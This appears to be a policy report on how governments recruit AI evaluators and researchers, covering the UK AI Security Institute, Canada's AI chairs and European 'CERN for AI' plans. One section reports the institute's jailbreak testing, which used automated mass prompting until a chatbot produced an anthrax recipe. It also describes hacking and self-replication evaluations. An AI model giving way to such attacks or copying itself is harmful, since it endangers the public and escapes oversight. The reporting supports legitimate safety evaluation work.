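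### Borrowed expertise and the frontier labs

A fellowship or secondment of a year or two mostly lends expertise to the government. If a researcher returns to her AI lab on schedule, the government has no more technical staff than before. The lab may well gain more from the exchange than the government does, because its employee now knows how the agency works, which tests it relies on, and which questions its officials forget to ask.

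Waiting for a security clearance can also use up part of a posting. LawAI says the wait is usually two to six months or more. If Dana had to wait four months before she could see classified material, she would lose a third of her year. She might then leave halfway through an investigation, and a lab that knew this could delay its answers until she had gone.

Borrowing specialists has one advantage over permanent hiring, which is that a steady supply of people on short postings keeps an agency's knowledge current. AI methods change so quickly that an official who left a lab three years ago may be an expert in techniques that labs no longer use. But the agency also needs permanent staff who can decide what to ask the specialists, check their advice for bias, and continue the work after they leave. The dismissals of 2025 removed many of the people who could have done this. As a result, the US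 government may be able to borrow more experts now than it could in 2023 but learn less from each of them.

Seconding even twenty safety researchers to government could leave the labs short of them for a year. Governments would avoid that problem by taking engineers who train models instead, and these engineers know things about training that an evaluator may never have seen.

The posting could instead be the first step of a longer career, as it already is in the Digital Corps. LawAI recommends that the president let Tech Force members apply for permanent federal jobs without competing against the public for up to three years after they finish. Former Peace Corps volunteers can already do this for a limited period. The change would cost almost nothing, and it would probably keep some of the younger recruits, for whom $150,000 is a good salary, but few of the managers whose shares alone are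 worth more than their federal pay.

LawAI also suggests sending government employees to work in companies for a year or two. For oversight, this seems better than borrowing staff from the labs, because the official's career remains in government and she returns with first-hand knowledge of how a lab works. However, the lab would have to give her access to useful information, and it could offer her a job at several times her salary before she returned.

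## The UK AI Security Institute as an employer

Britain hires AI researchers itself rather than only borrowing specialists. Its AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, many of whom gave up much better-paid work, so it is the best available test of whether a government can compete for frontier researchers. The institute has hired more successfully than its pay would suggest, but it has had more difficulty getting the labs to hand over models for its staff to test.

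### Origins, money and staff

The idea for the institute came out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads. He announced an AI Safety Institute that November at the Bletchley Park summit. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and focused it more on security risks, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025).

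The AI Security Institute says its funding is £66 million a year. The latest accounts of DSIT, the science and technology department, include £240 million for it over the four years to 2029–30. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million (*UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, Hürriyet Daily News). If the new money covers the same four years, the institute will have about £90 million a year.

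The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees at the institute in May 2026. The institute claims over 100 technical staff and also lists policy, operations and strategy teams, so the true total is probably higher. It gives no total, so the technical share is unknown.

Even so, a hundred technical people is a lot for a public body to recruit in under three years. Britain's Global Talent Fund for universities had attracted eight leading researchers by the end of May 2026, according to DSIT. The comparison is loose, because the fund was newer and covers all of science, but it suggests that a government can gather specialists faster by hiring them than by giving grants to their future employers.

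### Hiring outside the usual rules

British government departments normally have to fill posts through fair and open competition, which takes months. In 2024 the institute told the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, that the people it wanted were used to going from application to first day in about a week. The law already allowed exceptions when the needs of the civil service justified them, but a department usually had to get the commission's approval for each senior appointment. *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (Civil Service Commission, 2026) describes how the commission instead gave the institute "class approvals", which covered several hires for specified kinds of role before the institute had identified the people.

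Candidates still had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews. The institute reported regularly on whom it hired, and the commission publishes the names of the best paid. The commission first excepted a few posts from open competition, allowed more once it was satisfied with the reports, and has since given the same freedom to other public bodies. Another government could copy this exception at almost no cost, but it would not speed up security vetting. The institute works closely with Britain's intelligence agencies, and anyone who handles their secrets needs clearance first.

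Fast hiring helps only if candidates want the job. The AI Security Institute's August 2026 advert, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, promised "direct lines to No. 10" and called the institute the best place to shape both AI development and government action. The institute can also offer priority use of a public supercomputing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, and a chance to study models that nobody outside the labs has seen. Universities can't offer access to such models, and few can match the computing resources.

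The early senior hires probably attracted others. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team. Young researchers who joined them would learn from people they might otherwise have had to move to San Francisco to meet. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, came to London after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

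### What £145,000 can buy

The institute pays staff below senior leadership up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. Anthropic spends around six times as much on its average employee. The New York Times reports that many of the institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages. Some staff describe the job as a "tour of duty".

The pay is generous by civil service standards. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists research and software engineers paid or graded at a level departments normally reserve for directors. The AI Security Institute's 2026 job advert, *Director AISI*, offered £100,000 to £162,500. A director starting at the bottom of that range could earn much less than some of the institute's engineers.

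The institute could afford to pay more. If 100 technical staff all earned the £145,000 maximum, their salaries would total £14.5 million before pensions and payroll taxes, about 22% of the institute's £66 million budget. Doubling those salaries would cost another £14.5 million a year, roughly half of the October increase if that is spread over four years. But matching what Anthropic spends per employee would cost around £89 million a year for the same 100 people, more than the entire current budget.

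It is unclear whether higher pay would bring in better people. Someone who turns down $3 million for £145,000 would presumably also do so for £290,000, so part of the raise would go to people who would have come anyway. The raise might still attract an experienced engineer with children and a London mortgage, who could manage a large pay cut but not an enormous one.

### Two-year contracts

The institute doesn't seem to publish how long its staff stay. The closest thing to evidence is the commission's list for April to September 2025, which names 15 institute appointees at the senior pay level, all with temporary appointments approved for 24 months. They include the heads of testing and alignment, the chief information security officer and several engineers.

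None of the 15 was a secondment, although the same list contains many secondments to other public bodies. The institute's recruits had become government employees. An engineer in Dana's position would have to resign, and probably lose her unvested shares, to take one of these jobs. The offer is therefore less attractive than a managerial post in the American Tech Force, which lets people keep their old job and their shares. But giving them up also removes most of the conflict of interest that would stop a Tech Force manager from testing her own company's model.

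A two-year term is short for this kind of work. If all the technical staff left when their terms ended, the institute would have to replace about 50 people a year, though some will surely get extensions or permanent posts. The earliest listed appointments were approved in April 2025, so they come up for renewal around spring 2027, after two years in which the labs' offers have grown.

The leadership has already changed. Leung left her full-time posts as chief technology officer and prime ministerial adviser at the end of September 2026, for personal reasons. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she remains involved as vice-chair and has taken a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution. Adam Beaumont, who came from the intelligence agency GCHQ, was interim director in May. By November the institute had two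 directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

Frontier labs are the obvious next employer for an engineer with two years' experience of breaking frontier models. Leung did not go to one, which is mildly reassuring, but one departure is weak evidence of what the engineers will do.

### Breaking safeguards

Between November 2023 and December 2025, the institute's staff evaluated more than 30 advanced models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Much of this work is trying to make models do what their developers trained them to refuse.

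The New York Times watched four staff members try to get instructions for making anthrax out of a chatbot. They first asked for the ingredients in various ways, and it refused. They then used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment with a step-by-step recipe. Davies's team also got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model after about six hours.

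The time an expert needs to break a model's safeguards is a useful measure because no safeguard has yet held completely. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records weaknesses in every system the staff tested. But for certain kinds of malicious request, they found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart. At that ratio, a fifteen-minute job becomes a ten-hour one, which would put off many amateurs but not a determined group with some skill.

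The figure doesn't show how much the institute has improved safety, because it compares only two models, safeguards vary a lot between companies, and the labs employ people to do the same work. Davies says that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute had found a large number of vulnerabilities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some of the fixes probably wouldn't have been made without the institute, but outsiders can't tell how many.

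### Attacking a company network

Other tests measure what a model could do for an attacker who has already got past its safeguards. In one, the model must carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The length matters because a model may be good at each step separately and still fail partway through a real break-in. A skilled human would usually need about 20 hours for the attack, but in spring 2026 the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster.

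The result of such a test depends on how long the testers let the model try. In July 2026 the institute warned that cheap evaluations can make a model look less capable than it is, and that the most informative ones may be expensive, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An attacker with a larger budget than the government's testers could keep trying after the testers had stopped.

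The staff also test for abilities a model would need to escape human control. Success rates on their tests of self-replication, in which a model tries to copy itself, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Models are given this task, so the results are weak evidence of what they would do unprompted.

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because of its hacking abilities. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days later. A ministry that relied on outside contractors or newly arrived fellows would have struggled to do this that quickly.

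### Grants and the labs' loss

The institute has also put together more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers working on solutions to AI risks. Its own programme includes alignment, which it describes as how reliably AI systems behave as intended, and control, which means overseeing systems that may not. £15 million would pay about 100 people for a year at the institute's top salary. Grants can fund a professor in Toronto who would never move to London, though the institute has less say over her work than over that of its own staff.

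Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, warn against turning the institute into a research funder, because this could overstretch its technical staff. They are right that reviewing applications would take staff time. But if pay and contracts limit hiring, a grant programme still seems a sensible way to get safety research from people the institute can't employ.

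Whether the hiring makes AI safer also depends on what the labs lost. If there are as few full-time safety researchers as Olson guessed, a team of 100 could have taken a noticeable share of them. But the institute also recruits from universities and the intelligence agencies, and some of its software engineers would otherwise have built ordinary products. A tester who moves from a lab to the institute can examine several companies' models instead of one company's. On balance, such a move probably helps, as long as the companies let her see their models.

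### Testing by permission

No British law obliges a company to give the institute access to its models. In May 2024 a Commons committee praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team but expressed "major concern" that the institute could not get access to developers' future models, Research Professional News reported.

The labs cooperated for most of the next two years. In September 2026, however, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure the systems were secure before partners saw them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the explanation "Because they’re American companies". Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic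 could withhold new AI models*, reports that it was the second time in a month Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

A US executive order in June had already outlined a voluntary arrangement for companies to show some models to the US government before any other trusted partner, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. In October the administration dropped its request, and companies could again share models with the institute before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

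A lab may launch a model within weeks of finishing it, so 17 days could easily be the whole period in which a test might change the decision to launch. Without the labs' cooperation, the institute could still examine any model after release and download models whose weights are public, but it would learn about some new dangers only after the models that pose them were on sale.

The institute presents its closeness to the companies as a strength. It says its collaborations with them give it privileged access to their development methods and let it support their safety decisions. Narayan also defended voluntary testing in August 2026 but did not rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

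This argument has some merit. A company that cooperates willingly may explain an odd result over the phone, while one acting under a legal order may send only what its lawyers think the order requires. But the claim of privileged access is hard to reconcile with The New York Times' report that the institute's researchers don't receive information about how the top models are trained. Some companies may share more than others, but the companies decide what to share.

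### Calls for a law in 2026

The legal position had not changed by late November 2026, despite a good deal of pressure.

In July the Ada Lovelace Institute called for a regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it finds harm. It praised the AI Security Institute's technical ability but found it disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for an AI bill and a single regulator in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

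The most detailed criticism came on 18 November in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of statutory access to models and of any power to halt a release. The MPs note that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the government and a company assess a model differently. If Davies's team found the anthrax recipe and the company disagreed about how serious it was, the institute could write to ministers, but neither the institute nor ministers would have a specific power to delay the launch.

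Prime Minister Andy Burnham has emphasised an international agreement, which he hopes to reach through the G20 in 2027, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

### Former lab staff and current ministers

Many of the people who evaluate the labs used to work for them, or may do so next. Ian Hogarth, the investor who co-founded the institute and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. Few governments can expect everyone they appoint to give up an investment like this. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for $900 billion by May 2026. Each £1,000 he sold at the earlier valuation might have grown to around £200,000, before dilution from new share issues.

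Staff who sell their shares in AI companies may still hope to work for one later. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a September letter from Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, raised a related case. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Onwurah called this a clear conflict and asked whether the government could imagine one too serious to manage through recusal. Her letter concerned ARIA, but the institute's staff face a similar conflict on a smaller scale, since a tester whose contract ends in six months may not want to embarrass a company that might hire her.

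The institute in effect answers that it needs this experience. It advertises its senior recruits from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and there seem to be few other places to find people who know how a frontier model is built. A longer contract would help, and so might a paid gap before a tester joins a company whose models she has assessed. The institute can afford both. A ban on ever working for a lab would probably put off most of the people it wants.

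The institute's independence from ministers is harder to judge. It is part of a government department, and ministers can change its priorities, as they did when they renamed it. It still works on broader questions, including alignment and control, and in 2025 it published a study which found that chatbots can shift people's political opinions. The institute argues that its place in government gives it authority. Its advisory board, which includes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, can advise against a minister's decision but presumably can't overrule it.

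In November 2026, the institute's directors wrote to Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems. No lab would welcome this warning, so the letter is some evidence that the institute isn't captured by the companies. It is weaker evidence of independence from ministers, because the warning supported Burnham's calls at the time for international action on AI. A better test would be a finding that embarrassed the government, for instance about a model it had just bought for the health service.

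The institute keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. Publishing a working anthrax recipe would be reckless, but the secrecy also means outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has held back an awkward result.

### Washington and Brussels

The New York Times reported that the American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would receive about $10 million in 2026, roughly a ninth of the British institute's annual funding. If it spent all of this on salaries at the British institute's top rate, it could employ only about 50 people. The centre was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. The dismissals planned that year were for its parent agency as a whole, so we can't tell from them how many AI researchers the centre lost.

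The US centre's role in American policy is also unclear. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Yet the US government has more influence over the labs than Britain does, even though its centre is much smaller. In September, a request from the White House was enough to interrupt British testing, and Britain could only wait for the White House to change its position.

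The European Union has roughly the reverse of Britain's problem. Its AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office demand documents from companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU, evaluate the models itself and fine companies that refuse. But the office has found it hard to hire the technical specialists it needs to use these powers well. It must recruit within EU pay grades and normally takes only EU citizens, which excludes most of the American and British researchers whom the UK institute can consider.

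### People, computing, access and law

More computing would improve the institute's tests, as the institute implied in its July warning. More staff would help too, and the October money could pay for a good number of them. But a closed model runs on its developer's machines, so the institute needs the developer's permission to test it, even with time on a British supercomputer. Neither more computing nor more staff would have got the institute any new models from the two companies during those 17 days in autumn.

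Access is therefore the tightest limit at present. A British law could improve access, most easily at London-based Google DeepMind. For American companies, Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. A lab might respond by launching there a month later than everywhere else, which would deny the institute its early look and delay the product for British customers. Companies would also face conflicting demands if the US government told them not to share a model that British law required them to submit. The MPs' committee accepts that most leading developers are outside Britain's reach, which is one reason it also wants an international convention.

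A statute would be more useful for governing what happens after a test. The institute's staff already find serious faults in the models they test, but each company currently decides what to do about them. A power to delay a model's release in Britain would give those findings consequences, at least for British users.

Staffing is the constraint on the institute that could tighten fastest. Companies submit their models partly because the institute's testers find faults their own teams missed. If companies hired twenty of the best testers in 2027, when the first two-year terms end, they would gain less from submitting models, and legislation could not replace the lost expertise.

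## Canada's public AI institutes

Since 2017, Canada has mostly paid AI researchers to stay at universities rather than gathering them into one government body, as Britain did. The researchers choose their own projects, and some also work for companies. When the funding began, the main worry was that large American firms kept hiring Canada's best researchers.

### Three institutes and 143 chairs

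Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Richard Sutton in Edmonton had spent decades on methods that later became central to AI. The industry and academic leaders who planned the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy wanted to stop Canada's brain drain, according to RE$EARCH MONEY's *CIFAR unveils first cohort of AI chairs*. The federal government gave the strategy C$125 million for its first five years.

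Most of the money went through three institutes: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. They work with local universities, train students and help companies use AI. CIFAR, a research non-profit, runs the research chairs. An institute nominates a researcher, and CIFAR approves the choice. The funding lasts five years and can be renewed. Chairholders are usually professors, and the funding helps pay for their salaries and labs. ISED (2022), an evaluation by Canada's industry department, found that 42% of one institute's spending on chairs went to graduate students and 40% to salary supplements for the chairholders.

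The second phase has C$443.8 million for 2021 to 2031, and the government added C$174 million in 2024, according to ISED's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. Much of this pays for computing and for getting AI into businesses, while C$162.2 million is for attracting and keeping academics. In May 2026, CIFAR allocated the last C$24 million of the money for academics to 42 new and renewed chairs, which brought the total to 143 chairs (Hemmadi, 2026, *Canada’s AI research program names final batch of professors*).

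That comes to about C$114,000 per chair per year, less than a tenth of what Anthropic spends on its average employee. The comparison is imperfect because the chair figure leaves out the professor's university salary and includes money for students, who receive much of the funding. The chairs can't match a frontier lab's pay, but they can make an academic job better for someone who already wants one. Elissa Strome, who runs the strategy at CIFAR, told Hemmadi that some top researchers still choose Canada for its quality of life and its network of colleagues.

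The funding has been less stable than a ten-year budget suggests. In July 2025 CIFAR and the institutes asked for another C$186 million to continue the chairs until 2036, but that autumn's federal budget did not include it, as paNOW reported. In June 2026 the government promised more chairs and more recruitment from abroad in a new national strategy, according to University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization*. Gabrielle Ryan writes on the site Academic Jobs that the target is to increase the number of chairs from about 130 to nearly 200. Since there were already 143 chairs in May, the real increase would be closer to 55.

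### What the evaluations say about retention

In March 2021, CIFAR counted 55 of its chairs as recruited and 50 as retained. The recruits may not all have come from abroad. CIFAR's *Canada's top international AI talent grows to 80* (2019) says that 13 of the newest chairs had chosen to remain in Canada, while the other 21 were taking their first faculty job there, had come from abroad, or both. Someone who finished a doctorate in Toronto and became a professor in Edmonton could therefore count as a recruit. CIFAR doesn't seem to publish how many chairholders lived abroad before their appointment, or how many have since left.

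Some certainly did come from abroad. The 2026 group includes two researchers from New York University and a biologist from Florida.

In the 2022 evaluation, 39 of 52 chairholders said they had considered a similar job abroad. In ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025), 61% said so, and 72 of 120 chairholders answered the survey. These answers are weak evidence that the chairs kept them in Canada. People can consider a job without being likely to take it, and those who depend on a grant have a reason to tell the government that it matters. A survey of chairholders also leaves out anyone who turned down a chair and moved abroad.

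Figures for the whole country are mixed. Between 2015 and 2019, Canada rose 20 places to fourth in a ranking of countries by net migration of LinkedIn members with AI skills. But CIFAR named its first chairs only in 2018, so much of the rise may have come before then.

The Paulson Institute estimated that Canada had 10% of the world's most elite AI researchers in 2019, second only to the United States, and 3% in 2022, when it ranked sixth. ISED's explanation is that Canada's numbers kept growing but other countries' grew faster. That probably doesn't fully explain the drop in the elite group, which would have had to more than triple in three years for Canada's share to fall that far without Canada losing anyone from it. Either some people left Canada or dropped out of the elite group, or the samples were too small to measure a country of Canada's size. Sampling error is a real possibility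 because the Paulson Institute bases its estimates on samples of conference papers.

Students far outnumber professors, and less is known about them. Members of the three institutes supervised 504 students and postdoctoral researchers in 2017–18 and 1,431 three years later. In 2023–24, 310 people graduated under a chairholder's supervision, almost twice the target. Neither evaluation established where graduates went. The 2022 evaluators planned to survey former trainees but had contact details only for members of one fellowship scheme.

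This gap is serious because a chair could keep a professor in Montreal for ten years while most of her students, a dozen researchers trained in Canada, leave for frontier labs in San Francisco.

### A fair test of the chairs

A witness told a parliamentary committee that 130 researchers are in Canada "thanks to" the chairs, according to openparliament.ca. That is true only if all 130 would have left, or never come, without the chairs. ISED, by contrast, listed attribution among the limits of its evaluation. Of the 51 chairholders who answered a question about other funding in 2022, 43 also had money from Canada's main research councils.

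The best test would compare researchers who narrowly won a chair with researchers who narrowly missed one. If 90% of the winners and 75% of the others were still in Canada five years later, the chairs probably kept about 15 of every 100 winners in Canada. CIFAR and the institutes presumably have the names needed for this comparison. If CIFAR approves nearly everyone it considers, it will have too few near misses to compare, and the institutes would have to share their own shortlists.

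Another approach is to compare Canadian AI professors with Canadian professors in a nearby field, such as databases, before and after 2017. Both groups have the same salaries and face the same house prices, but only the AI professors have special chairs. The comparison would probably understate the strategy's effect, because Silicon Valley companies are keener to hire AI professors. No independent study of either kind seems to exist.

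If 61% of the 143 chairholders really would have worked abroad, the C$162.2 million kept about 87 people in Canada, at C$1.9 million each. If only one in five of those 87 would have worked abroad, the cost was about C$9 million each. Even that could be good value if the professors' students also stay, but the data on graduates is missing.

### Professors with a company job

Chairholders may also work for a company, and people interviewed for the 2022 evaluation said this helps attract researchers to Canada and keep them there. CIFAR's online directory lists a company for 13 of the first 100 chairholders in alphabetical order. Five are listed at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic, and others at companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Samsung. The directory isn't fully up to date, since it lists Marc Bellemare under Google Brain, which Google merged into DeepMind in 2023.

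A university may be much better off sharing a professor with a company than losing her entirely. She keeps teaching and supervising, and her students meet someone who knows how a large lab works. The company can also give her computing power that the public system has been slow to provide. A federal project to give AI researchers more computing power ran one to two years late and spent nothing in 2022–23.

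University posts can also help keep researchers in Canada when a company closes its office there. Sutton, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski led a DeepMind office in Edmonton while they were professors at the University of Alberta. After DeepMind closed the office, the three stayed at the university, and CIFAR renewed their chairs in 2026. If they had worked only for DeepMind, they might have had to move to London to keep their jobs.

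Working part-time for a company makes a professor less independent. A professor who spends two days a week at DeepMind has probably signed confidentiality terms, so she can't tell her students or a parliamentary committee everything she knows. She may also hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses the company. Dana, the lab engineer on a year's leave in government, could avoid most of her conflicts of interest by staying away from certain cases. That is harder for a professor whose whole research field overlaps with the company's business. Universities could at least publish each professor's company posts and shareholdings, and CIFAR could keep its directory current.

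Companies also help fund the institutes. Amii, Mila and Vector each get about half of their revenue from non-federal sources, including provinces, industry partners and service fees, in line with the 50% target Ottawa set. ISED doesn't give the companies' share for each institute, but private money makes up 23% of revenue across all the organisations it funds under the strategy.

The research has moved closer to industry too. Institute researchers wrote 16 papers with company authors in 2017–18 and 276 in 2020–21. Chairholders reported 880 peer-reviewed papers in 2020–21, so nearly a third may have had a company co-author, if the two counts cover the same work. These counts don't show that any company changed a finding, and joint papers are often how academics get access to data. But an institute with Google and Microsoft among its partners would need some courage to publish a harsh assessment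 of their models.

### Safety research at the institutes

CIFAR awards chairs for excellence in AI, and safety is only one of many topics. The funding is flexible, and people interviewed for the 2025 evaluation gave AI safety as an example of a subject that chairholders could therefore turn to quickly. David Duvenaud in Toronto and David Krueger in Montreal work on safety.

The same flexibility can also fund work that may make AI less safe. When CIFAR renewed Duvenaud's chair in May 2026, it also renewed Jeff Clune's. Clune had recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which Hemmadi describes as a start-up trying to build AI that improves itself, valued at US$4 billion in its first funding round. Public money was therefore supporting both a safety researcher and a founder whose company may speed up the AI race. Keeping both in Canada meets the strategy's own goals, but it could help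 or harm safety. The government could easily shift the balance towards safety by reserving some of the new chairs for safety research.

Canada founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Its annual funding is less than a tenth of the British institute's. The Canadian institute depends heavily on people who already have jobs elsewhere. CIFAR runs a research programme for it, and both of the programme's directors, Nicolas Papernot in Toronto and Catherine Régis in Montreal, hold CIFAR chairs.

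Borrowing professors in this way is cheap, and they can publish what they find without fearing for their jobs. It suits research that takes several years. It is much less suited to testing a new model in the days before release, which takes a standing team with computers and an agreement with the lab. Canada's pool of experts is also small, so some of the people best able to judge a frontier model may work for the company that built it. (CIFAR's directory shows no company for Papernot or Régis.)

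### Bengio and LawZero

In June 2025 Bengio, the best-known safety advocate at any of the three institutes, launched a separate non-profit, LawZero, with about US$30 million from donors. LawZero aims to build what Bengio calls a Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals of its own. Such a system might supervise other AI agents by estimating the probability that an action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability was too high. The idea depends on those estimates being accurate, including for agents smarter than any that exist today.

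LawZero presented its non-profit structure as protection from commercial and government pressure, but there were probably practical reasons too. Mila is a community of professors who each run their own projects, and nobody can order forty of them to spend five years on one system. A chair mostly pays for students, who leave when they graduate. Mila also has to help businesses adopt AI and find half of its money outside the federal government. LawZero can hire engineers to work full time on a single plan.

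LawZero's US$30 million would pay for about 25 people for a year at Anthropic's average cost per person, so it can't train a model anywhere near the scale of the frontier labs' models. It also depends on donors, and critics could object, as they did to the Horizon fellowships, that private funders are choosing which risks get attention.

LawZero started inside Mila, and Bengio is still a professor in Montreal with a CIFAR chair, so his decision was not a rejection of public institutes. Without Mila, a similar project might well have begun in California. But Canada had by then committed over C$500 million to its AI strategy, and its most prominent safety researcher still went to private donors to fund a large, focused safety project. The institutes are good at keeping professors and training students, although they were never designed to assemble a team of engineers to work on one idea.

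A government could fund such a team directly so that it would not need to find industry partners. The team would then depend on ministers, which has its own dangers.

### Britain's Alan Turing Institute

Britain's Alan Turing Institute faced those dangers in 2025, when Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, warned that it could lose £100 million of public funding unless it did more for defence (BusinessCloud). In August the institute agreed to "step up" this work (Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025)). Staff complained to the charity regulator, about 50 of more than 400 employees learned that they might lose their jobs, and the chief executive resigned (Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure*). UKRI, the public agency that funds the institute, then concluded that the institute's value for money was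 "not yet satisfactory" and told it to adopt a single mission built on national resilience, security and defence (*Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*). One employee had called a single focus "too narrow" (Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*).

The Alan Turing Institute's new head, George Williamson, used to run the government unit that builds devices for Britain's spy agencies. He accepts that the institute can't match the big labs' budgets and wants it to build smaller models that Britain owns. He also doubts that AI will wipe out humanity (Stan, 2026, *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*), so research on that risk is unlikely to be a priority. By the end of November 2026 reviewers saw "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress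 on ‘value for money’* (2026). Recruitment may be harder to fix, because in October the institute offered £96,000 to £115,000 for a distinguished scientist to work on language models (The Alan Turing Institute, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*), while the AI Security Institute, also in London, can pay considerably more. One minister would find it harder to redirect Canada's three institutes, because half their money comes from elsewhere. However, some of that money comes from the companies whose models they might need to criticise.

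## Proposals for a European "CERN for AI"

Some European researchers and policy experts want a public laboratory, usually called a "CERN for AI", with enough computing power to do frontier research and enough money to hire people away from frontier labs. This would be much more concentrated than Canada's approach, which spread AI money over three cities and let professors keep their university jobs. The European Commission has used the same name for a far smaller scheme, and on 2 December 2026 seven countries launched a laboratory of intermediate size.

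### What CERN does

CERN is the European laboratory for particle physics, near Geneva. Twelve countries founded it in 1954, partly to stop physicists from leaving for America after the war. Its members share the cost of accelerators that none could easily afford alone. The founding treaty bars CERN from military work and requires it to make its results public.

The AI proposals adopt only some of these features. All would pool public money and recruit from many countries, but they differ on whether researchers should work in one place and whether they should publish everything.

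Proposals for a "CERN for AI" also tend to overlook who employs the physicists who use CERN. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, states that CERN employs some 70% of the world's leading particle physicists. That can't be true in the ordinary sense of "employs", because CERN has only a few thousand staff, many of them engineers and technicians, and universities elsewhere pay most of the 10,000 or more scientists who use it. A faithful copy for AI would therefore be more like a shared computing facility than a large employer.

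### CLAIRE's hub

The idea dates from June 2018, when 600 researchers launched CLAIRE, a network that campaigns for European AI research. According to CLAIRE (2023), more than 2,100 experts backed it within ninety days, and nine EU governments later expressed support. Its broad mission was to strengthen AI research and innovation in Europe. CLAIRE's *FAQ* describes a network of existing centres around a new central facility.

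The central hub would have a "Google-scale" data centre, robotics laboratories, and places to test self-driving vehicles, farm machinery and automated experiments. CLAIRE wanted the infrastructure to be publicly owned and run, but doesn't seem to have published a staff number or pay scale. Juijn and colleagues found that comparable proposals would cost between €25 billion and €110 billion.

Nobody has built the hub. In February 2026, two of CLAIRE's founders, Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, were still arguing for a single pan-European centre, according to CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026).

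### The Centre for Future Generations' plan

The most detailed version is the 2024 plan by Juijn and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank. Their laboratory would have the narrower mission of making general-purpose AI trustworthy, which they treat as an unsolved scientific problem. It would run three to ten research programmes at once on approaches that companies neglect. One might design systems with mathematically proven limits on their behaviour, and another might work on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find out how a model reaches its answers by studying its internal workings.

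The plan would cost about €31.5 billion over three years. Of this, €24.5 billion would pay for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", the links between them, and the buildings. Each superchip contains two AI chips. If each chip does the work of about two and a half H100s, the laboratory would have roughly a million H100-equivalents, compared with the 1.7 million that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI. CFG chose the number of superchips in 2024 to keep up with the leading companies by 2026, so it would need more now.

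The laboratory would have 3,000 staff, at an average cost of €500,000 each per year. The researchers would work in one well-connected city, and the computers would be housed on one to five campuses wherever there is land and electricity.

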